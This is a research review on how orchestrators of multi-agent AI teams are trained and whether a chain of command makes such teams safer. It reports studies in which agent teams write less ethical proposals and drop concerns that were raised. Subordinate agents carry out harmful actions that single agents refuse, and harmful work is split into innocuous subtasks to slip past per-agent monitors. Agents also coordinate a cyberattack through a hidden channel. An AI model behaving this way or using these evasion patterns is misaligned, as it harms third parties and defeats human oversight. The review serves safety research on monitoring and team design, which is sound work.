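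Training then has to assign credit to individual choices. Puppeteer uses a standard method called REINFORCE, which makes every choice in a run more or less likely in proportion to the reward for the whole run. If the orchestrator calls an unnecessary summariser on the way to a correct answer, that call gets the same credit as the call that solved the problem. The difference appears only over many runs, because runs without the summariser use less computation and are right just as often. *COLLATOR* (2026) also points out that rewards for whole runs don't identify what each of an orchestrator's decisions contributed.

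### How an orchestrator learns to run workers in parallel

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a larger system called Agent Swarm. Its orchestrator can use tools itself or create workers and give them tasks. Moonshot trains only the orchestrator, while the workers run on fixed earlier versions of the model. The orchestrator treats the workers' reports like search results or other outside information.

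Keeping the workers fixed makes it simpler to assign credit. Whether the team's answer is right doesn't show which workers did well, so if the workers learned too, training would reward or punish them for each other's work. Fixed workers also can't learn to send blank replies, as the reasoning agent in the jointly trained pair did, but they can't learn to write better reports or raise better objections either. The orchestrator's decisions are still judged together by one outcome, so the problem that *COLLATOR* describes remains.

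The reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (workers created) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the result)

The first part counters an orchestrator's tendency during training to do everything itself and never find out whether workers would help. On its own, it would encourage the orchestrator to create workers with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewards finished subtasks. Both weights shrink to zero during training, so that eventually the orchestrator is rewarded only for the quality of the result.

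Moonshot also limits the number of "critical steps", a measure of how long the team takes. The count for each stage is the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest worker. Suppose that in the merger job the news worker takes 6 steps, the operations worker 8, the filings worker 20 and the orchestrator 1. The stage then has 21 critical steps, although the team takes 35 in total. If two workers share the filings and take 10 steps each, the stage has only 11. Adding a second news worker instead would not reduce the critical steps, because the team would still be waiting for the filings.

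The training tasks are designed to favour teams. They require broad searches, many lines of reasoning or long documents, and a single agent would struggle to finish them within its step limit. The prompts include no instruction to work in parallel, but the orchestrator has many chances to discover that parallel work helps.

### What the training achieved

With a pool of larger models, Puppeteer's average score on four benchmarks rose from 68.9% to 77.3% as the orchestrator learned, and it used fewer tokens. Before training, it scored about the same as the best competing method (69.0%), so its lead came from what it learned. With a mixed pool of small models, the average rose only from 62.7% to 63.2%. When all the agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 50.7% to 61.5%.

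The trained orchestrator relied on a small set of agents instead of building a clear chain of command. It often returned to an agent that had already contributed, so agents could check and revise earlier work. Dang and colleagues compare this to sustained internal debate. The agents can respond to each other's reasoning, but only the orchestrator decides who gets another turn. If it learns that critics rarely change the answer, it may stop calling them, even in the rare case where a critic would be right.

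Agent Swarm raised K2.5's score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, from 60.6% to 78.4%. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, the score rose from 72.7% to 79.0%, and the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent.

Much of the gain on BrowseComp may come from keeping context windows small. A single K2.5 agent that discarded its accumulated history as the window filled up scored 74.9%, achieving about four fifths of the swarm's gain without any workers. These comparisons also don't separate the effect of training the orchestrator from the effect of having workers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes K2.5 as the most openly documented industrial case it found, but says it isn't documented well enough to reproduce.

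Running more workers at once doesn't guarantee a faster result. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared models as orchestrators. K2.5 ran the most workers at once but saved no more time through parallel work than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. An orchestrator can lose time by waiting for a slow worker or repeating work.

### When several agents learn at once

If several agents are learning, they may also have to settle on a common way of working. In *DICE*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a team in which one agent tries to divide the problem while another expects to debate it. Either approach can work if every agent follows it, but a mixture is incoherent. They prove that a team can lose performance indefinitely if it keeps switching between conventions like these.

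The proposed remedy, entropy regularization, rewards agents for keeping their choices somewhat varied. If this reward is strong enough compared with the agents' influence on one another, only one stable pattern of behaviour remains, and learning converges on it.

A small example shows what this can and can't do. Two agents each choose to divide or debate, and they score 1 if they choose the same. In the standard version of the method, an agent chooses to divide with probability

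1 / (1 + e^(−(2q − 1)/τ))

where q is the chance that the other agent divides and τ is the strength of the regularization. At τ = 0.2, there are three solutions: both agents nearly always divide, both nearly always debate, or each chooses at random. Above τ = 0.5, only the random solution remains, and the agents fail to match half the time. Now suppose that dividing together scores 1 and debating together scores 0.5. At τ = 0.4, the only solution has each agent dividing 89% of the time. The method therefore works well when one convention is better but may not break a tie. A leader can break a tie by announcing which convention to use.

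DICE lets the strength of regularization vary between agents and situations. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, it beat comparable methods by an average of 4.3 points when it adjusted only the prompts and 8.5 points when it also trained the models. The mathematical condition that guarantees a single solution can be too strict for large language models, so Xie, Zhou and colleagues treat it mainly as a guide to design. The guarantee may therefore not cover the systems they tested.

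### Do stronger models need less structure?

Some results suggest that stronger models need fewer agents. During training, Puppeteer came to use fewer agents per task with larger models, but about the same number with small ones. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the larger models solving problems sooner, which made it safe to stop early. When Kim and colleagues varied team size, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while debates among agents running on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

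Kimi (2026) reports that K3, Moonshot's next major model, scored 90.4% on BrowseComp with a context window of a million tokens and no method for managing it. That is 12 points higher than K2.5's score with a swarm, and the announcement doesn't mention a swarm for K3's score. If a single agent achieved it, a stronger model with a larger window improved performance on this benchmark more than a hundred workers had.

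Moonshot still uses teams, however. The same announcement describes K3 analysing 391 gravitational-wave events with more than 20 agents at once. Kimi's *Agent Swarm* page lists K3 with up to 300 workers and 4,000 steps, compared with 100 workers and 1,500 steps for K2.5. Workers can still save time when there is a lot to read, even if a stronger model does not need them to find an answer.

Other evidence suggests that strong models benefit from structure. The mathematical prover whose agents explored alone and then checked together beat independent agents when all of them ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the strongest models of 2026, though it probably used more computation. In Puppeteer, a trained orchestrator helped the mixed pool of larger models more than the mixed pool of small ones. In Kim and colleagues' regression, the benefit of efficient coordination did not depend significantly on the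 model's ability (p = 0.65).

These results are easier to reconcile if the benefit of a team depends on how well a single model does on the given task. A stronger model succeeds alone on more of the old tasks, which leaves less for a team to add. People then give it harder tasks, on which it fails often enough for second attempts and checks to be useful again. Structure that makes up for a specific weakness, such as a small context window, is the most likely to become unnecessary. Having agents work at the same time or try different approaches may stay useful for longer.

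### Does a learned structure carry over?

To save computation, Moonshot trained its orchestrator with small workers first and then switched to larger ones. This suggests that some of what it learned with weak workers was still useful with stronger ones. But training continued after the switch, so the orchestrator could adapt. It might do worse if a developer replaced its workers without retraining it. For example, it might split up a task that a new worker could handle all at once.

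Reusing a structure on new tasks may be harder. In the ProgramLab experiment, the better structure for the same ten agents depended on the task. Puppeteer keeps learning from its scores on completed tasks, so its later results don't show how well it would do on unfamiliar tasks without feedback.

Peng and colleagues' two MMLU-Pro rows offer a rough test of how well experience transfers. Agents with experience from BBH reached 85.6% at their best setting, slightly more than the 84.8% for agents with experience from MMLU-Pro itself. Under fully decentralized control, the agents with BBH experience scored 84.1% and those with MMLU-Pro experience scored 64.3%. The lower score averages only two runs, 46% and 82%, so it is a poor guide to the typical result. Still, experience from the same benchmark did not reliably help. It did lead the centralized and decentralized branches to rely on nearly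 the same mix of agents.

A merger report has no answer key, so an orchestrator couldn't learn from it the way Puppeteer learns from arithmetic. Experts could grade a few hundred reports, or the developer could train the orchestrator on financial questions with known answers and hope that what it learns also works for merger reports. But if workers who agree are nearly always right on the training questions, the orchestrator may learn to stop as soon as they agree. On a real merger, the workers could all agree on a wrong conclusion because none of them had opened the loan contract.

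## Does a chain of command make a team of agents safer?

In several experiments, teams of agents under a manager behaved worse than a single copy of the same model. A worker that sees only its own part may not notice what the finished product will do, or may notice and leave the problem to another agent. Asking the manager to check more did not reliably help, but making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole product usually helped, especially when the team also had written safety requirements. It is unclear whether flat teams are safer, because the few direct comparisons found small or inconsistent differences.

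### Twelve tasks where profit and ethics conflict

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on twelve tasks. Ten were based on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies, for example over discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. In these tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. The other two tasks were software projects. One was a program to recommend news articles, where false stories tended to attract more views. The other was a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

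In the consultancy, managers, specialists and interns emailed each other, and a communications director wrote the proposal. In the software team, a project manager divided the work among coders, who approved each other's finished parts. Language models graded the proposals for business value and for ethics, meaning how well the proposals followed principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. The researchers ran the software team's finished programs and measured the results. The table gives the team's average score minus the single agent's, on scales from 0 to 1.

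| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | +0.550 | −0.045 | +0.062 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | +0.163 | −0.007 | +0.013 |

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on business and lower on ethics in all three settings. Single agents refused the consulting jobs more often, and a refusal earned the top ethics score, but this explains only about 22% of the gap in ethics scores on those jobs. Human raters who didn't know where the proposals came from also gave teams lower ethics ratings, 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

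With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in the consultancy and the sepsis project but stayed the same in the news project. GPT-4.1 teams were about as ethical as single GPT-4.1 agents, but only because both scored low. A better-behaved model can therefore make a better-behaved team, but developers can't assume it will without testing the team.

### How a team loses an ethical concern

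In one consulting task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25%. It mentioned that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and some minority communities, who paid more late fees and refinanced more often. A single agent refused to target them, proposed fairer loans, and scored 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A team proposed finding more such customers through the postal codes of low-income areas. Some of its agents had raised ethical concerns, but all that remained of these in the proposal was a plan to document business reasons in case regulators asked. The proposal scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

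Shen and colleagues found that agents with broad roles tended to raise concerns, while agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections just did their part. Some agents ignored emails about ethics and then stopped emailing the colleagues who sent them. When an agent refused to take part, the others carried on without it. A refusal that would end the job if the agent were working alone may therefore only remove one member from a team.

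In one run of the news project, a team's documentation included reducing misinformation among its goals, but its code ranked the articles most likely to be false at the top. As a result, 88% of its recommendations were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent. Different agents had written the documentation and the code, and the coder may have thought it was listing suspicious articles for review. So the failure does not necessarily mean that any agent was willing to spread false stories, but a reader who checked only the documentation would have thought the program was safe.

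### A manager and eight coders

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used versions of the same tasks to find out why teams do worse and what helps. The basic software team was already a hierarchy. A project manager divided the job into eight parts, one for each coder. The coders shared a folder of files but could not message each other. The manager could read the files and run programs but had no editing tools. All nine agents used the same model, and the researchers usually ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

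In the sepsis project, the program had to decide whether to treat or discharge each of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The team had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000. No program can meet both goals. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. A budget of $1,000 per patient pays for only 14 treatments, so a program that stays within it misses at least half of the sepsis cases.

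The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught. A program that treats everyone catches every case, so the score depends more on which goal the agents favoured than on how good their program was.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team scored about 59 points lower than a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The published differences between arrangements imply that the Mythos Preview team caught at most 16% of cases on average, and that the single agent caught at most 75%. The target was 95%, so the team would not have been safe by the task's standard even if it had matched the single agent.

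In the news project, the agents had to recommend 50 articles from a set of 90, 45 of which were misinformation. At most 5% of the recommendations could be false, and together they had to attract at least five million views. Neither goal was possible with a full list of 50. The 50 most viewed articles had only about 4.3 million views in total, and because only 45 articles were true, any list of 50 had to include at least five false ones, or 10%.

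On this task, the Mythos Preview team scored only 3 points below a single agent, while the gap for the other four models was 12 to 17 points. The model with the largest gap on one task had the smallest on the other, so a developer can't use a team's result on one task to predict how safe it will be on another.

### Testing, finding harm and fixing it

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves the others to deal with a problem that any of them would have handled alone. Darley and Latané studied this in 1968 in people who witnessed an emergency. In a software team, it may mean that no coder runs the finished program on real data, because each has been asked for only one part. Or a coder may run it, see that it misses sick patients, and do nothing because the faulty part belongs to someone else.

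To measure this, another language model read the record of each run and noted whether any agent had tested the whole program on real data, seen it miss patients, and tried to fix it. The researchers then estimated the gap between single agents and teams, first without accounting for these behaviours and then accounting for each in turn.

| What the estimate allows for | Gap between single agent and team |
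|---|---|
| The model only | 24.1 points |
| Also whether any agent tested | 18.4 |
| Also whether any agent saw harm | 16.8 |
| Also whether any agent tried to fix it | 3.9 |

The three behaviours therefore account for 84% of the average gap across the five models, with trying to fix the harm accounting for the largest part. Other things being equal, runs in which an agent tried to fix harm scored 35.8 points higher. Runs in which an agent saw harm scored 17.6 points lower, presumably because there is more harm to see in bad programs.

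These estimates don't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. The researchers decided which runs had a team, but not which agents tested or fixed anything. If the agents in one run were more cautious, they might test more and also write a program that treats more patients, even if the testing changed nothing. The 84% is also an average over models that behaved differently. For Opus 4.7 alone, the three behaviours account for 56% of the gap.

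In the news project, they account for only 16%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.055). Agents in the basic teams noticed harm in about 7% of runs, compared with 27% in the sepsis project. Diffusion of responsibility may therefore plausibly explain much of the gap in the sepsis project, but not most of the gap in the news project.

### Which remedies helped

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several changes to the basic team, but none reliably closed the gap. They added reviewers, had coders review each other's work, or had the manager review all the work. They then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. In other versions, they required coders to report any safety concern to the manager, or told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system.

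A group chat for all nine agents helped some models. It also helped somewhat to have the manager write a safety document before dividing the work and share it with every coder. In another version, the manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and free to change any file. Combining the safety lead with the document helped most reliably. The table shows how many points each change added to the basic team's safety score. For comparison, the last row shows how many points higher the single agent scored than the basic team.

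| Change | Sepsis, Mythos Preview | Sepsis, Opus 4.7 | Sepsis, Opus 4.6 | Sepsis, all five models | News, all five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +54.2 | +15.9 | −2.8 | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety document | +53.5 | +15.8 | +7.3 | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +78.9 | +23.1 | +37.6 | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Lead and document | +84.2 | +29.0 | +36.1 | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead | +59.5 | +35.7 | +34.8 | +24.1 | +12.4 |

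On the sepsis project, the safety lead alone did better on average than a single agent. On the news project, it hardly helped, and even the combination closed only about two thirds of the gap. The document seems to work differently from the lead, because it did not make agents test more or find more harm. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious in their own parts of the work.

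The safety instructions alone can't explain the safety lead's success on the sepsis project, because telling all eight coders to look after the whole system didn't work reliably. Giving that duty to one coder worked much better, as one would expect if agents were leaving the problem to each other.

### Authority over the parts and over the whole

The manager in the basic team could decide what the parts were and who would do them, but a coder could complete its part perfectly and the finished program could still be unsafe. Reporting concerns to the manager doesn't solve this if none of the coders runs the whole program, because then they have nothing to report. If the manager does learn of a problem, it still has to work out which part caused it and get a coder to change that part.

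The safety lead had authority over the whole system. If the program missed too many sick patients, the lead could find the cause and fix it in any file, including another coder's. The lead was still a coder and got its role from the manager, so this remedy adds a second kind of authority to the hierarchy without removing the first.

The coders' reluctance to step outside their own parts is partly justified. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and that agents can also cause harm by taking on work nobody gave them. Naming a safety lead gives one agent permission to work on every part while the others keep to their own. But a lead that can change any file can also damage any part of the program. The researchers did not test a faulty safety lead, but experiments on factual errors have found that mistakes by the agent at the top of a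 hierarchy can do more damage than mistakes by agents lower down.

A manager's power to reject work may also affect a report's wording more than its recommendations. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, managers could send a report back for revision up to twice. The finished reports used 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", than reports from flat teams. The writers' first drafts showed no such difference, so the extra hedging came from revision. The experiment did not measure safety, but the consultants in the bank example responded to ethical concerns similarly, by adding protective language to a plan that stayed harmful.

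### Flat and hierarchical teams on the same jobs

The software results don't show whether a flat team would have been safer, because every team had a manager. In their consulting tasks, however, Srinivasan and colleagues compared a flat team of eleven agents with a hierarchy of twelve, in which a partner delegated through four managers.

The researchers report that, when prompts put business first, the flat team of Opus 4.7 agents scored 0.81 points below a single agent on the 1-to-7 ethics scale, and the hierarchy scored 0.95 below. However, 81 of the 150 single-agent runs had no usable score, mostly because requests to the grading model failed, and the missing scores were concentrated in six of the ten scenarios. The researchers therefore made two further checks.

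| Comparison with a single agent, Opus 4.7 | Flat team | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | −0.81 | −0.95 |
| Only the four complete scenarios | −0.68 | −0.51 |
| All runs, graded by a smaller model | −0.74 | −1.22 |

Both teams did worse than a single agent in every version, but which team did better depended on the check. Shen and colleagues also varied the structure of their consultancy, in a sample of 90 organizations. Hierarchies and hub-centred teams scored slightly lower on both ethics and business, but structure had little effect on the gap between teams and single agents. On current evidence, whether the job is divided among agents matters more for safety than whether one of them is in charge.

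As in the software projects, giving one agent responsibility for the whole result helped. With Opus 4.1, adding an ethics lead with explicit authority over the team raised the proposals' ethics scores above a single agent's. This lead was outside the normal chain of command, so it didn't depend on the managers to pass concerns upward. Combining the ethics lead with a safety document worked best.

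These experiments don't show how often the problem arises in ordinary work. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and no program could meet all the goals in their software tasks at once. Many real jobs have a solution that is both safe and affordable, so a team that finds it need not sacrifice either goal. But real organizations do face such conflicts, and their instructions may state the budget more clearly than the harm.

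### When workers see less than the whole

The strongest reason to worry about a hierarchy's safety is that each worker sees only a small part of the task. Suppose that in the merger job, the orchestrator asks one worker to list the employees with the highest pension costs and another to calculate the savings from dismissing everyone on a list. Neither request mentions age, but together they produce a plan to dismiss mostly older employees. An agent with the whole task might notice this and object, but each worker sees only a routine calculation.

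People can exploit this deliberately. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group had Claude break harmful work into harmless-looking subtasks for other Claude agents. Monitoring each agent separately can miss such a plan because no single agent's record looks harmful enough to raise an alarm.

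Workers may also carry out requests that they can recognise as harmful. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) tested six leading models alone and in pairs, in which a superior agent gave orders to a subordinate. In the pairs, agents used their tools to take harmful actions in up to 65% of cases on tasks that the same model mostly refused when asked directly. The superior behaved as if delegating the work removed its responsibility, and the subordinate followed instructions it would have refused as a single agent. Neither giving the subordinate stricter prompts nor reminding the superior of its accountability was enough on its own.

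This is more direct evidence against a chain of command than the gap between teams and single agents, since the pairs had few other complications. But it doesn't show that equals would do better. Anderson also describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a cyberattack through a hidden message board, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. No official leader told them to. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator made them more inclined to defer to other agents, so habits learned in a hierarchy may cause trouble even in a team without one.

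A leader can also prevent some conflicts between equals. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), several simulated users had their own agents, which had to share resources. The agents sometimes stalled or overrode other users' requests. When they shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved the results. The experiment used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, but it mainly measured how well the groups coordinated. In a group food order, the results improved when agents couldn't order until they had read their messages, a rule that doesn't require a leader.

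### What people can check

The best argument for a hierarchy is that people know where to look. One agent approves the result, and a team of one manager and eight workers has eight channels to read, compared with 36 if all nine agents can message each other privately. But a group chat can put all the messages in a single channel without a hierarchy, and it sometimes made Srinivasan and colleagues' teams safer.

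In a large team, people can't read everything, even if every message passes through one point. The thousand agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem produced about two billion tokens. One person reading full-time at 300 words a minute would need about 40 years to read that much, assuming three words for every four tokens. Martin describes how Anthropic relied on software instead. Each agent worked in an isolated environment without internet access. An automatic classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor later reviewed every action. Requests to the model, the shared files and the database all went through one gateway. The lead agent had no special role in these controls, so a flat team could use them too.

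Such a monitor needs some independence from the agents it watches. Anderson recommends using a different model, ideally from another family, because copies of one model may start to misbehave together. A monitor also has to consider different agents' actions together, or it could approve each step of a harmful plan.

Having one accountable agent is also of limited use, because the agent in charge may not have caused the harm. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) recommends testing how the outcome would change if one component had behaved differently. For the faulty news recommender, an investigator could correct the ranking code and see whether the misinformation disappears. The investigator could then rerun the project with a brief that states the limit on misinformation. If the coder writes the ranking correctly, the manager's original brief was part of the cause.

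Records of what the agents did and tests of the finished product are better evidence than the agents' own accounts of who was responsible. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) studied pairs of agents that made risky decisions together and found that what they said about responsibility had little connection with how much they compromised.

Only people and companies can be held legally responsible for the damage agents cause. Anita Srinivasan (2026) argues on a law journal's blog that emerging liability rules for AI agents assume a single agent, although a primary agent now often delegates to agents built by other companies. A chain of command can show which agent gave an instruction, but it doesn't settle whether the company behind that agent, the company behind the worker agent or the customer who combined them should pay.
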